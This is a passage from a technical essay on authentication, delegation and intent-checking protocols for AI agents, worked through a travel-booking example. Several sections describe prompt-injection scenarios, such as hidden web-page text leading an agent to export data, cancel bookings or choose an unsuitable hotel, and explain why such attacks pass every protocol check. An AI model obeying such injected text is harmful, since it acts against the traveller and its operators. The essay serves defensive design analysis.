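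The experiment has several limits, most of which Fleming and colleagues acknowledge:

- A program that always knew the right answer replied to every question. A real traveller might misunderstand the question or take an hour to answer, and the count of model calls would not show the delay.
- They ran each test once and did not estimate how much the results might vary.
- The SGD test covered one flight service, with one pattern of ambiguity.
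- The scoring accepted an answer if it contained the expected text or the expected text contained it, and nobody compared these scores with human judgement.
- The test did not cover the handshake or layer 9's other proposed job, helping large groups of agents to reach a consensus.

They also deliberately left security out of scope. Both agents rely on the shared context to interpret their messages, so if a malicious agent could add a false meaning during clarification, every later message that used the term might pass validation and still be wrong. The layer is supposed to check content before it reaches the main model, but the tested version used a language model for the grounding, so hidden instructions in a request could mislead that model too.

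### Agent-OSI and AIPF

*Agent-OSI* and AIPF both cover most of an agent's communication needs in one diagram, but they concentrate on different gaps.

| Job | What *Agent-OSI* adds | What AIPF adds |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and encryption | Layer 1: nothing new | Requirements for mixed media, mostly using QUIC and MoQ |
| Messages and sessions | Layer 2: inboxes that hold messages for agents that are offline | Requirements for resuming a session and cancelling part of it |
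| Identity and permission | Layer 3: existing standards | Existing and developing standards |
| Payment | Layer 4: a quote and a receipt tied to one request | Nothing |
| Evidence of completed work | Layer 5: a common interface for logs and proofs | A requirement for traceable actions, but no mechanism |
| Descriptions of skills | Layer 6: existing formats such as those of MCP and A2A | A requirement for signed descriptions that agents can find across organisations, but no mechanism yet |

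*Agent-OSI* makes its most specific contribution in layer 4, where it uses HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". If the hotel's agent charges a few cents for each search, it would answer a request with a 402 and a signed quote giving the price, the payee, an expiry time and the kind of receipt it accepts. The travel company's agent would pay and present the receipt. The quote and receipt are tied to a fingerprint of the original request, so the travel company cannot use one receipt for two searches, and the hotel cannot apply the quote to a different request.

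The prototype sold computer-generated images and settled payments on a local test blockchain. Making an image took about 4.1 seconds and confirming the payment about 1.8 seconds. For a very simple request, payment took up about 98% of the time, so this version would suit an expensive job better than thousands of quick searches. Keeping negotiation and delivery off the blockchain cut the computation charged there by about 51%, compared with a design that recorded more of each session on it. All the agents ran close together on a favourable test network, where the system completed at most about 20 paid sessions a second.

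The top layer of *Agent-OSI*, "semantic interoperability", covers less than its name suggests because it standardises only the form of skill descriptions and leaves agreement on their meaning to future research. For example, it would not help an airline work out which Tuesday a traveller meant.

AIPF is more a list of requirements than a protocol. Sarker and colleagues name six gaps, including how to find agents across organisations, how to verify a chain of delegation, and how to move a task's context when an agent moves to another machine. They explain well why QUIC cannot handle the whole session by itself. It can keep a connection alive when a phone changes networks, but does not preserve the task's state or permissions. They want a stable session identifier, single-use tokens for resuming a session, an acknowledgement of the last message received, and a check that nobody has altered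 the context.

The draft does not yet define a protocol for this. Its diagram leaves the session management protocol blank, and its section on new protocol work is marked "TBD". Sarker and colleagues expect to build most of AIPF from existing IETF standards. The diagram's order is also loose, since TLS has a separate box at the bottom even though QUIC's opening handshake includes TLS.

### New functions and new diagrams

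One way to judge these proposals is by what a receiving agent would have to do differently. Scoped cancellation would require the hotel to identify the right booking and report whether it had stopped, finished or could not be undone. *Agent-OSI*'s payment scheme would require the hotel to tie its price to one request. Compulsory clarification would require the airline to ask about the airport before it booked. Each needs shared rules because the two companies cannot get the result by acting separately. Mixed live media also needs shared rules in the transport.

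The rules for a common context identifier belong in the same group, but they could be short. Shared travel vocabularies are also needed, though airlines and hotels are better placed to write them than the designers of a general protocol. Much of layer 8, the lower half of AIPF and layers 1, 3 and 6 of *Agent-OSI* require little new from a receiver, since they mainly organize existing standards. Mapping MCP or A2A onto MoQ also requires little new, even if it makes some exchanges faster.

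The framework can still be useful as an arrangement of parts. In Vienna, Justin Richer saw it as describing slots that the groups working on identity and authorisation would fill. Trammell wanted to use it only as a reference for terminology, and Farrell suggested that dropping it might be best. Eliot Lear called frameworks a risk and recalled an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody ever deployed. But he thought the effort would be worth something if it produced one or two working building blocks.

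## Authentication and delegated authority

The hotel can use the trip's identifier to find which booking a message concerns, but it still has to decide whether to act on the message. It may need to know which machine is calling, which agent is calling, which principal the agent is acting for, and what permission the agent has. Knowing one of these does little to establish the others. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, observes that knowing which software made a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it. Conversely, a service can often confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it.

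| Fact | Main mechanism | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine | TLS and mutual TLS | Between TCP and HTTP |
| Which agent | Workload identity and signed HTTP requests | Application layer |
| Which principal | A login, recorded in an OAuth token | Application layer |
| What permission | The scope and audience of an OAuth token | Application layer |

### Identifying the machine and the agent

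On an ordinary web connection, TLS identifies only the server. The server presents a certificate that ties its domain name to a cryptographic key, and proves that it holds the key. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates, so an airline, for example, can tell that the machine calling it belongs to a particular travel company.

This stops working when a gateway or load balancer ends one TLS connection and opens another, as often happens. The airline then authenticates the travel company's gateway and can't tell which of the agents behind it sent the request. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), an IETF draft by engineers from six companies including Amazon, OpenAI and Okta, describes this problem and how to combine existing standards for agents.

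The draft identifies the agent itself using workload identity, where a workload is any running program. The IETF's WIMSE group is standardising this, and SPIFFE is a compatible scheme already in wide use. Each agent gets a name such as `spiffe://travel.example/agents/booking`. The company's identity system can check the agent's software and the machine it runs on before issuing a credential for that name. The credential is short-lived, and the agent renews it automatically.

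The agent can then sign each request. One WIMSE option attaches a small signed token containing the intended receiver, an expiry time and a unique number. Another signs parts of the HTTP request, including its method and a hash of its content. Both kinds of signature travel with the request, so they still reach the receiver when a gateway opens a new connection. But someone who copies a signed request could send it again, so the receiver has to enforce the expiry time and check for repeats. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credentials, so that injected text cannot make the model reveal them.

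Web Bot Auth, another IETF group, is working on cryptographic authentication for automated programs that visit websites (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). This would suit a hotel that has no account for the visitor and only wants to know whose program is reading its prices. A signed agent card would not help the hotel, because it identifies the card's publisher, not the caller.

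"Agent" can mean a software product, one running copy of it, or a subagent that the copy created for part of the job. Flanagan reports that the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed this ambiguity at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, because existing standards have not always distinguished a piece of software from an instance of it. An airline needs only the name of the company behind an agent to send a bill, but it must identify the instance to stop one faulty copy without blocking hundreds of others.

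### Identifying the principal and the permission

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The program sends the user to an authorisation server, where the user logs in and approves particular permissions, called scopes. The server gives the program an access token to attach to its requests. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP and A2A, explains that the service receiving the token checks it but does not issue it.

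A typical token lists the user (`sub`), the program (`client_id`), the scopes, and the audience (`aud`), which is the service that should accept it. Many are bearer tokens. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares these to cash because a thief can use them as easily as the owner. Binding a token to a key fixes this, since the program must also prove that it holds the key. The audience also limits the damage from a stolen token, because a hotel that checks it will reject a token addressed to the airline.

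### What MCP and A2A require

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that servers reached over HTTP "should" follow its OAuth rules, while a server on the user's machine should take its credentials from its environment. A server that supports authorisation must accept only tokens meant for it, and must not pass on any others. The client must name the server when it requests a token and send the token with every request. If the token lacks a permission, the server should list the missing scopes so that the agent can ask the user to approve them.

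According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision also requires clients to check which authorisation server sent a response, when the response identifies it. This prevents a malicious server from collecting login codes meant for a legitimate one.

Perhaps few servers use any of this. Hyrax (2026) repeats a finding from the security company Astrix that only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth, though the figure may include servers on users' own machines, which are not supposed to use it. Hyrax also describes OAuth as mandatory for servers reached over HTTP, but the specification uses the weaker word "should".

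In A2A, the agent's owner chooses how clients authenticate and lists the accepted methods on the agent card. The credentials travel outside the A2A message. In Ghumare's example, the client puts a bearer token in an HTTP header. If the agent needs more authority partway through a task, it can move the task to the "authorisation required" state.

### The trip's token over three hops

Suppose the traveller has logged in at the travel company and allowed the personal agent to arrange trips. The request goes from the personal agent to the travel company's agent, then to the airline's agent, and then over MCP to the airline's reservation server. The token at each hop depends on how the agents pass on authority:

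| Method | To the travel company's agent | To the airline's agent | To the reservation server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forwarding | For the traveller; audience: travel company; arrange trips | The same token | The same token |
| Token exchange | For the traveller; audience: travel company; arrange trips | New token for the traveller, acting through the travel company's agent; audience: airline's agent; book flights | New token for the traveller, acting through the airline's agent; audience: reservation server; hold and confirm seats |
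| Attenuated delegation | For the traveller; arrange a trip on 8–9 December for up to $1,800 | The same limits, plus: one return flight for up to $450 | The same limits, plus: flight XY412 only, within five minutes |

Forwarding the token unchanged is the simplest method and the most dangerous. Anyone at the airline who found the token in a log could use it to arrange other trips in the traveller's name. If the airline checks the token's intended audience, it will reject the token anyway. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids forwarding and requires a server that calls another service to use a separate token.

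In token exchange, an agent sends the token it received to an authorisation server and gets a new one for the next hop. When two companies, such as a travel company and an airline, have separate authorisation servers, Kasselman and colleagues recommend an extra step. The travel company's server issues a signed grant, and the airline's server accepts it and issues its own token. This works only if the airline trusts the travel company's server to vouch for the traveller, which probably requires a contract.

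The new token can hide the agent or reveal it. Trent (2026), in *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, describes the two options as impersonation, where the token names only the user, and delegation, where an `act` field also names the agent. A delegated token for the reservation server might contain this, leaving out the expiry time and signature:

```json
{
  "sub": "traveller-5512",
  "aud": "https://reservations.airline.example",
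  "scope": "hold_seat confirm_booking",
  "act": {"sub": "airline-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "travel-company-agent",
      "act": {"sub": "personal-agent"}}}
}
```

Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) shows why the extra field matters. If a web page tricks an agent into exporting a customer list with an employee's token, the log shows the employee making a legitimate export at 2 a.m. With delegation, the log would also name the agent. However, the token exchange standard includes earlier agents in the chain only for the record, and services must not use them when deciding whether to allow a request.

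Token exchange doesn't guarantee that authority shrinks, because the authorisation server sets what each new token permits. Attenuated delegation builds that guarantee into the token. One such design is the macaroon, which researchers, mostly at Google, described in 2014. The issuer uses a secret key *k* to calculate a keyed fingerprint *s*₀ = H(*k*, identifier). The personal agent adds a limit by calculating *s*₁ = H(*s*₀, "up to $1,800"), and passes on the identifier, the limit and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The travel company can add another limit in the same way, giving *s*₂, but it can't remove the budget limit without *s*₀. The issuer, which holds *k*, repeats the calculation and checks every limit.

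Only a holder of the root key *k* can verify a macaroon, so the airline would have to ask the issuer to check it. Related designs use public-key signatures that anyone can check. With either design, the reservation server has to interpret the limits correctly. A limit of "up to $450" protects the traveller only if the server compares it with the total fare, including taxes and baggage fees.

Authority doesn't always shrink when it is delegated. In the minutes of the IETF's Vienna meeting, Justin Richer says that attenuation often means expanding rights within a limited scope. For example, a traveller can't write to an airline's reservation database, but the airline's agent must do so to book the seat.

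### The confused deputy

A service becomes a confused deputy when a caller gets it to use rights that the caller lacks. The name comes from a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy about a compiler that had permission to write to a computer's billing file. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The user had no right to write to the file, but the system checked only the compiler's rights.

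In the travel example, the risk is greatest between the airline's agent and the reservation server. Suppose the travel company's agent asks the airline's agent to cancel a stranger's booking, by mistake or because hidden text misled it. If the airline's agent uses a service account that can change any booking, the reservation server will accept the request because it checks that account's permissions rather than the user's. Trent thinks the user's identity is usually lost this way when an A2A request leads to an MCP call, though he gives no figures.

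With a delegated token, the reservation server can check both that the airline's agent may cancel bookings and that this booking belongs to the traveller. If a gateway replaces the token with its own, the server can no longer tell which traveller the request is for. Some gateways add a header naming the user. The header helps with record-keeping, but the server cannot rely on it without verifying that the gateway wrote it.

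The confused deputy problem can also arise during login. An MCP server may connect its clients to another company's service using the same client identifier for all of them. Once a user has approved that identifier, the other company may skip the approval screen. An attacker who registers as a new client of the MCP server could then use the earlier approval to gain access without the user's consent. MCP therefore requires such a server to ask the user to approve each newly registered client.

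None of these checks helps if injected text causes the personal agent to cancel the traveller's own flight. The token is valid and the booking belongs to the right person, but the traveller did not want to cancel it.

### Eon's experience

Eon, a cloud data company, describes its use of A2A in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Its assistant, Buzz, passes questions to specialist agents. About twenty of these run inside the same service, and Eon uses A2A for the agents outside it, including ones that customers build.

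Eon's engineers found that A2A had no dedicated field for identifying the person asking a question. This affected the answers because terms like "active customer" can mean different things to different teams and regions. The engineers put the person's identity into A2A's context identifier, in the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The remote agent parses this identifier and reads the company's data catalogue with that person's token.

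This works because Eon controls both ends. Between companies, a name inside an identifier is only a claim, and a dishonest agent could put any traveller's name there. The engineers warn others to be careful about copying the method because A2A 1.0 discourages clients from creating context identifiers unless they know how the server will process them.

They considered provenance, the record of where an answer came from, an even bigger gap. An answer like "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" is weak if a second person can't check how the agent got the number. Eon wrote an A2A extension to carry this information. A traveller comparing fares would similarly need to know when the airline quoted a price and under which fare rules.

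Eon would still choose A2A, mainly because it can read an agent's abilities from its card and add the agent without writing new code. Eon's experience seems to conflict with the Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, which reports a view that A2A is already building in identity for agents. Both accounts could be right, because a protocol can identify an agent well and still have no field for the person the agent acts for.

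### Whether OAuth fits agents

The panel at that roundtable, with people from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Solo.io, thought OAuth suited agents poorly. It gives people broad, lasting access after a slow, careful authorisation, whereas agents need access that is quick to obtain, narrow and easy to revoke. The panel wanted new building blocks for this. In Vienna, Kathleen Moriarty also said OAuth had been found not to fit, and mentioned proposals by Dick Hardt and by Kasselman. Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, described a system called AAuth, which ties many interactions to a "mission", the goal they all serve.

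Kasselman's own draft, however, builds on OAuth. Slides for an earlier version criticize a tendency to invent new "AI" protocols and propose repairing specific gaps in the old standards. According to the IETF's record, the WIMSE group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (2026), by Ni and Liu of Huawei, also applies WIMSE to agents. NIST, the US standards agency, is working on the subject too, for example in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

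Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge some gaps in OAuth. They assume that someone has already turned a task in ordinary language into a list of scopes, and don't cover that step. They also say that the existing standard for asking a user to approve something on another device doesn't work well for approvals in the middle of a task. In their view, clicking "yes" in the agent's own window doesn't authorise anything until the authorisation server turns the click into a grant.

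Extending OAuth seems easier to justify than replacing it. Narrow, short-lived tokens already meet part of the panel's complaint, and many companies run authorisation servers. A replacement would still have to translate "get me to New York" into permissions, which is the hardest part.

### Revocation and ownership

Short-lived credentials reduce the need for revocation, because a company can wait for them to expire. But a chain of exchanges can lengthen the wait. If each token lasts five minutes and each agent exchanges its token just before that token expires, the last of three tokens can work for almost 15 minutes after the traveller withdraws permission. An authorisation server can prevent this by never letting a new token expire later than the old one.

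The airline can cut off access faster by asking the issuer whether a token is still active each time it receives one, though this requires an extra call. Or the issuer can send out a notice when it revokes access, using OpenID's Shared Signals Framework. Pamela Dingle warned in Vienna that revoking a session is much harder than starting one, especially if the agent is no longer available. Revoking a token also doesn't refund a ticket that the agent has already bought.

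Naveed Ihsanullah raised a problem that arises even when credentials expire as planned. If the traveller disputes a charge six months later, the airline's log might identify the agent as `spiffe://travel.example/agents/booking`. By then the key has expired, that copy of the agent no longer exists, and another company might own the domain. Ihsanullah argued that audits are worth building only if they can identify who was responsible, and asked whether anyone was working on durable ownership. Thomas Hardjono asked about recording owners for legal liability and said the American Bar Association was interested.

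Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident logs that record the agent, the user, the action and the decision to allow it. These logs are necessary, but do not by themselves connect an agent's name to a company that a court can hold liable. The airline could record the responsible company's legal name with each booking, which would depend on contracts as much as on protocols. The IETF discussed auditing at a session in San Francisco called AUDIT, whose agenda listed privacy and the difference between logging and auditing.

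### The privacy cost

Stephen Farrell assumed in Vienna that authorisation information would accumulate at every hop. From the token above, the reservation server can identify the traveller's personal agent and the travel company that took the request. A single booking reveals little, but companies that receive the same identifier could combine their records from many bookings.

Requests to agents can also be more revealing than web browsing. Flanagan imagines someone who needs a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A list of the airline websites they visited would include none of these details. No company involved needs all of them, but anyone who could link the agents' messages might piece them together.

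A token can grant permission without naming the person, which is enough for a fare search. An airline needs the passenger's name to issue a ticket, but a travel company could give each supplier a different identifier for the same traveller so that suppliers can't easily match their records. Kasselman and colleagues also suggest tokens that the receiver can't read and has to ask the issuer about. This reduces what the airline and its logs reveal, but the issuer learns where and when the traveller's agent uses each token.

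### Two precedents: TLS and email

Authentication can be added late and still succeed, as it did when Netscape added TLS without changing TCP. But most certificate authorities check only that an applicant controls a domain, so a fraudster who registers a convincing name can get a valid certificate for it. Mutual TLS, which also authenticates the client, has existed since the 1990s, but public websites mostly identify users by asking them to log in at the application layer.

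Email's 1982 standard had no check on the sender, and anyone could write any address in the "From" line. The main remedies became IETF documents between 2006 and 2015:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a signature to the message, which the receiver checks with a key published under the signer's domain.
- **DMARC** lets the owner tell receivers what to do when neither check supports the domain in the "From" line.

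All three use DNS and leave the basic email protocol unchanged, which shows that sender authentication can be added to a system already in use. However, intermediaries can make the checks fail. Forwarding often breaks SPF because the forwarding server isn't on the list, and a mailing list that adds a footer can break a DKIM signature. Agent gateways can cause the same failures by opening new connections or editing signed requests.

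Email senders needed pressure from large receivers to adopt the authentication standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three in February 2024, 42 years after the email standard was published. A spammer can still set them up correctly for their own domain, but the receiver gains a reliable name to which it can attach a reputation. Similarly, an airline that authenticates agents could block a company whose agents had caused trouble, but would know little about a company it had not dealt with before.

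### Where each fact belongs

The placement test gives a different result for each fact:

| Fact | Who has complete information? | Useful partial version | Who bears the cost? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine | The two ends of the TLS connection | The IP address, which is cheap but weak | Both companies, which manage certificates | TLS, with mutual TLS between regular partners |
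| Which agent | The company that runs it | Mutual TLS, if no gateway intervenes | The sender signs and the receiver checks | A signature on each request, in the application layer |
| Which principal | The authorisation server where the principal logged in | A name supplied by the agent, within one company | The server's operator, and the principal in lost privacy | A token, and only when the receiver needs to know |
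| What permission | The authorisation server knows the grant, and the reservation server knows what the request would change | A gateway that blocks obvious excesses | The airline, which checks every request | The reservation server, using a token addressed to it |

When a travel company's AI agent sends a request to an airline, trust matters most for the agent's identity and its permission to act. Only the travel company knows which of its agents made the request, and it could name the wrong one to avoid blame. The airline should therefore treat the agent's name as a claim by the travel company and hold the company responsible for whatever the agent does.

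The airline running the reservation server has good reason to protect its own records but less reason to protect the traveller, since it earns money even from a booking the traveller didn't want. The traveller therefore needs the authorisation server to set tight limits before the request reaches the airline.

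## Checking that a request matches what the user wanted

Tight limits on a token reduce the damage an agent can do, but don't show that the traveller wanted a particular booking. Intent verification means checking that a requested action is one the principal wanted. When a hotel receives a booking request, this involves four claims, from easiest to hardest to check:

- Form: the message has a date, a room type and a price in the expected fields.
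- Integrity: nobody has altered the message since the sender wrote it.
- Limits: the booking stays within bounds the traveller approved, such as a maximum price.
- Purpose: the booking serves what the traveller meant, which was to attend a meeting in New York on Tuesday.

Ordinary code can check a request's form by comparing the message with a shared schema, and its integrity by verifying a signature. It can also check limits if someone has written them down in a machine-readable format. Checking the request against the traveller's purpose takes judgement, because the traveller has probably never written most of that purpose down.

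Integrity is of limited use in a chain of agents, because each agent writes a new message to the next. The travel company's agent turns "Get me to New York" into a request for one room. A signature on that request shows that the travel company's agent wrote it, but doesn't connect it to anything the traveller said. However, a short statement of the traveller's limits can pass along the whole chain unchanged. Such a statement, signed on the traveller's behalf, is called a mandate.

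### How AP2 signs a mandate

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes AP2 as an extension for A2A, MCP and a related shopping protocol.

AP2 uses two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. The payment mandate covers how the agent may pay. The credential provider, which supplies the payment details and might be a digital wallet, checks that one. A mandate is "open" while it contains only limits, and "closed" once it refers to one particular purchase. If the traveller wants the agent to buy a room later without asking again, the process works like this:

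1. The agent drafts the limits as two open mandates and includes its own public key.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the traveller's wallet app, shows the limits and asks for consent, perhaps with a fingerprint. Ordinary code must run this screen, not a language model.
3. The trusted surface signs both mandates, and the traveller can leave.
4. The agent finds a room, and the hotel signs an offer that lists the room and the total price.
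5. The agent writes two closed mandates containing a hash of that offer, which is a short fingerprint of its contents, and signs them with its own key.
6. The credential provider compares the payment with the traveller's limits. If it complies, the provider issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The hotel checks that the hash matches its offer and that the offer meets the limits in the checkout mandate. It then takes the payment.
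8. The hotel and its payment processor return signed receipts.

A traveller who is present at the time of purchase approves the finished offer directly. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that an ordinary checkout page can often serve the same purpose.

According to the specification, the agent itself is a potential attacker, so the hotel and the credential provider must do their checks in ordinary code, even if a language model handles the rest of the sale. Because the mandate contains the agent's key, someone who copies the mandate can't use it.

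Under AP2's *Agent Authorization* rules, a hotel that doesn't recognise one of the limits must treat the check as failed. The hotel returns an error, and the agent can then ask the traveller to approve the exact purchase. Failing the check is safer than A2A's default for extensions, where an agent that doesn't support a spending limit ignores it and carries on.

How much the signature proves depends on who made it. An issuer that the hotel trusts, perhaps a bank, can give the traveller a digital credential and vouch for the screen that uses it. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key after its app asks the traveller. This is simpler to set up, but the hotel has to trust every such company. It also has no evidence beyond the company's own claim that the traveller was asked.

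### One hotel mandate

AP2 does not yet define how one shopping agent can pass a mandate to another, so suppose the personal agent books the hotel itself. On Saturday 5 December rooms are expensive, and the traveller tells the agent to wait for a better price. In simplified form, the traveller approves this:

```
Open checkout mandate
  Merchants   Midtown Hotel or Station Hotel
  Items       1 standard room
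  Stay        8 December to 9 December
  Agent key   personal agent
  Expires     6 December, 18:00

Open payment mandate
  Maximum     $400 including taxes
  Card        ending 4444
  Linked to   the checkout mandate above
  Agent key   personal agent
  Expires     6 December, 18:00
```

The checkout mandate's standard limits cover merchants and items but not dates of stay. Someone in the travel industry would have to define a date limit, with a unique name, a set of fields and an exact rule for checking it. A hotel whose software lacked that rule would have to refuse the mandate.

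On Sunday morning the agent misreads an advertisement for an upgrade and tries to buy a suite for $620. The credential provider refuses to issue a payment token because the price exceeds the $400 limit. It would also refuse if an attacker had misled the agent, since the check doesn't depend on why the agent made the request.

Later that morning the organiser emails the traveller to say that the meeting has moved to Boston. At noon the price of a standard room at the Midtown Hotel falls to $390. The personal agent has access to the email but does not connect it with the booking, and buys the room. Every check passes, and the signed receipts are good evidence that the traveller approved the purchase, even though they no longer wanted the room.

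A shorter expiry would reduce this risk. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, and its sample mandates last one hour. But an agent waiting for a price drop that may take a day needs a longer mandate.

The two mandates also give the traveller some privacy. The list of merchants can contain hashes instead of names, and the agent reveals only the entry for the hotel it's dealing with. The Midtown Hotel therefore doesn't learn that the Station Hotel was the alternative. The hotel also signs its price before it receives a mandate, so it can't raise that offer to match the traveller's maximum.

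Some of AP2's protection depends on the agent following its rules. An agent must not use an open mandate for a second purchase until it receives a receipt showing that the first one failed. A faulty agent could break this rule and book both hotels for $780. The credential provider ought to enforce the rule too, since it receives both payment requests.

AP2's "verifiable intent" only partly addresses the risk of an agent misinterpreting its user, although the documentation says it does so directly. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, so if the agent misunderstands, it drafts the wrong mandate and the user has to notice. In AP2's sample request, for a $150 rabbit, the agent supplies the text for the confirmation screen separately from the mandate. The trusted surface has to check that the two agree, or the user could sign a mandate that differs from the text on the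 screen.

### Permissions and missions

The traveller may also want to limit actions that don't involve a payment, such as letting an agent change a booking but not cancel it. Krishnan's request for the IETF's Vienna meeting lists a draft on agent operation authorisation as relevant, and proposes access tokens tied to the specific operations an agent may perform for a user. A separate IETF draft, *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026), requires an authorisation to state the agent's mandate, the constraints on its actions, and how long the authorisation lasts. These proposals extend signed limits beyond shopping, but code can still check a request only against limits that somebody has written down.

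The "mission" in Dick Hardt's AAuth links many actions to one stated goal. For example, the flights, the hotel room and any restaurant booking might all belong to the mission "attend Tuesday's meeting in New York". Jeff Lombardo described a mission as the machine state of the original request and the work derived from it. George Fletcher pointed out in Vienna that Karl McGuinness has proposed something similar, called mission-bound authorisation.

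A mission could have helped when the meeting moved to Boston. The hotel mandate contained nothing about a meeting, but the personal agent could have ended the mission and told every agent working on it to stop. In Vienna, Nicholas Jones sketched a process in which agents declare their intent and declare it again when the goals change, even if the parties stay the same. The personal agent would still have to notice that the email changed the goal.

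A mission label also doesn't show that an action serves the mission. An agent could attach the New York label to a room in Las Vegas, by mistake or because someone misled it. This strengthens Ted Hardie's case for keeping such labels separate from permissions. A mission is broad so that it can cover work nobody listed in advance. If a hotel treated the mission as permission, an extra night or an expensive dinner might seem to be allowed. The hotel should use the mission to find related bookings and the mandate to decide what to sell.

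### Recording what people approve

A person who reviews an agent's work can judge its purpose, but that judgement is easily lost in an email or chat. *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony*, an October 2026 post on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog, describes a proposed standard record, the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP). CHAP can run as an ordinary MCP server.

CHAP has seven core methods, which let participants read a workspace's rules, join it, leave it, create a task, update a task, complete a task and read the log. A coordinating program adds each accepted message to the log in order of arrival. An optional review feature lets a person approve, reject, override, abstain or escalate. In the post's example, Alice changes the opening of an agent's draft reply to a customer. The record contains the exact change, her reason ("Too apologetic for a routine update") and a field called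 `intent_preserved`, set to true.

An employee at the travel company could similarly replace the agent's choice of hotel and write "Too far from the meeting". That reason gives the company information about the traveller's purpose that the price cap and dates did not. After collecting many such records, the company might find that its agent often chooses hotels in the wrong part of town.

Signatures, verified identities and a tamper-evident log are optional in CHAP. This may suit a small team whose members trust each other. An outside hotel would need them, because without them `human:alice` is little more than a label, and whoever runs the log could change the entries unnoticed. Even a signed approval shows only that Alice approved the booking, and she may not have read the details carefully.

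### Why prompt injection gets past every layer

Prompt injection is hard for a protocol to prevent because a model receives web pages, other agents' messages and its principal's instructions as one stream of text. Developers can mark where each piece came from, but the model still uses all of it to decide what to do.

Suppose text on a hotel's web page misleads the travel company's agent into choosing an unsuitable hotel. TLS connects the right machines, the agent signs the request with its own key, and its token is valid. If the mandate allows that hotel, the request also passes the limits check. Another signature wouldn't help, because the agent would add it after the model had made the bad choice. The limits still reduce the damage, because the agent cannot spend more than the maximum or pay a merchant that isn't on the list.

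Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a set of trust layers to use alongside MCP and A2A, and they acknowledge this problem. In their design, a registry signs an identity card for each agent. The card identifies the agent's developer, code, operator and setting, and gives the largest set of permissions it may ever use. When agent A asks agent B for something, the permissions for their session are:

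*S*_session = *S*_policy ∩ *S*_A ∩ *S*_B

*S*_A and *S*_B are the maximum permissions on the two cards, and *S*_policy is what B chooses to allow A. The symbol ∩ means that a permission must appear in all three sets. If B's owner accidentally writes a policy that allows everything, A still gets only what both cards permit.

This rule could be too strict for a hotel booking. The hotel's agent can write to the reservation database and the travel company's agent can't, so the session wouldn't include permission to write. Cards that listed jobs such as "book a room" would avoid the problem, but the examples in *InterSAGE* are permissions for systems, such as reading files.

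Zou and colleagues evaluate the design by reasoning about it and leave performance measurements to later papers, so they report no success rates for attacks or defences. They assume an attacker who can intercept and insert network messages and take control of an agent's behaviour, but cannot extract its key. They compare InterSAGE with three other designs under four kinds of failure. The three designs are AgentMesh, Microsoft's trust layer for agents; AIP, which uses tokens whose scope narrows at each step; and BlockA2A, the team's earlier design, which is based on a blockchain.

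| Failure | InterSAGE | AgentMesh | AIP | BlockA2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy mistakenly allows every tool | Holds | Breaks | Partly holds | Holds |
| An attacker gets the operator's credential | Partly holds | Breaks | Breaks | Partly holds |
| A sub-agent claims more authority than its parent has | Holds | Partly holds | Holds | Not covered |
| An attacker rewrites old logs | Holds | Partly holds | Partly holds | Holds |

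InterSAGE's designers rate it as holding in three of the four cases they chose and partly holding in the other. Their ratings assume an honest registry and secure software for holding the keys, and experiments could give different results.

None of the four failures involves an agent misusing permissions it really has. Zou and colleagues call such misuse a "cognitive failure" of the model and place it outside the protocol. This boundary is reasonable, but it means InterSAGE cannot prevent the unsuitable booking and can only keep a trustworthy record of which agent made it.

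### Who can check each claim

The placement test gives these results for the hotel booking:

| Claim | Who has complete information? | Useful partial version | Who bears the cost? | Where the check belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The hotel's software, which has the schema | A gateway that rejects malformed messages | The companies that maintain the schema | The hotel's booking software |
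| Integrity | Anyone with the message, its signature and the signer's public key | TLS on each connection | The signer and the companies that check | A signature on the mandate, in the application layer |
| Limits | The credential provider for the payment, and the hotel for the room and dates | A rule in the agent's harness that blocks obvious excesses | The traveller, who has to read the limits, and both checking companies | The credential provider and the hotel, using signed mandates |
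| Purpose | Only the traveller | A personal agent that asks before a costly or irreversible step | The traveller, in time and attention | The traveller, through a trusted screen |

Trust in the party checking a request matters most when it checks limits and purpose. The hotel earns money from a sale, so it shouldn't be the only party checking the price. AP2 sensibly gives the spending limit to the credential provider, which has less to gain from an expensive room.

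The hotel lacks the information to check whether a booking serves the traveller's purpose, and it has little reason to look for it. The personal agent has far more information, including the email about Boston, but text can mislead it. The agent can watch for changes and raise questions, but ordinary code should decide when it must ask the traveller. For example, the code might always require a fresh confirmation for a non-refundable booking but never for a fare search. The traveller would then have fewer questions to answer and might read them more carefully.

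### A false tip to the police

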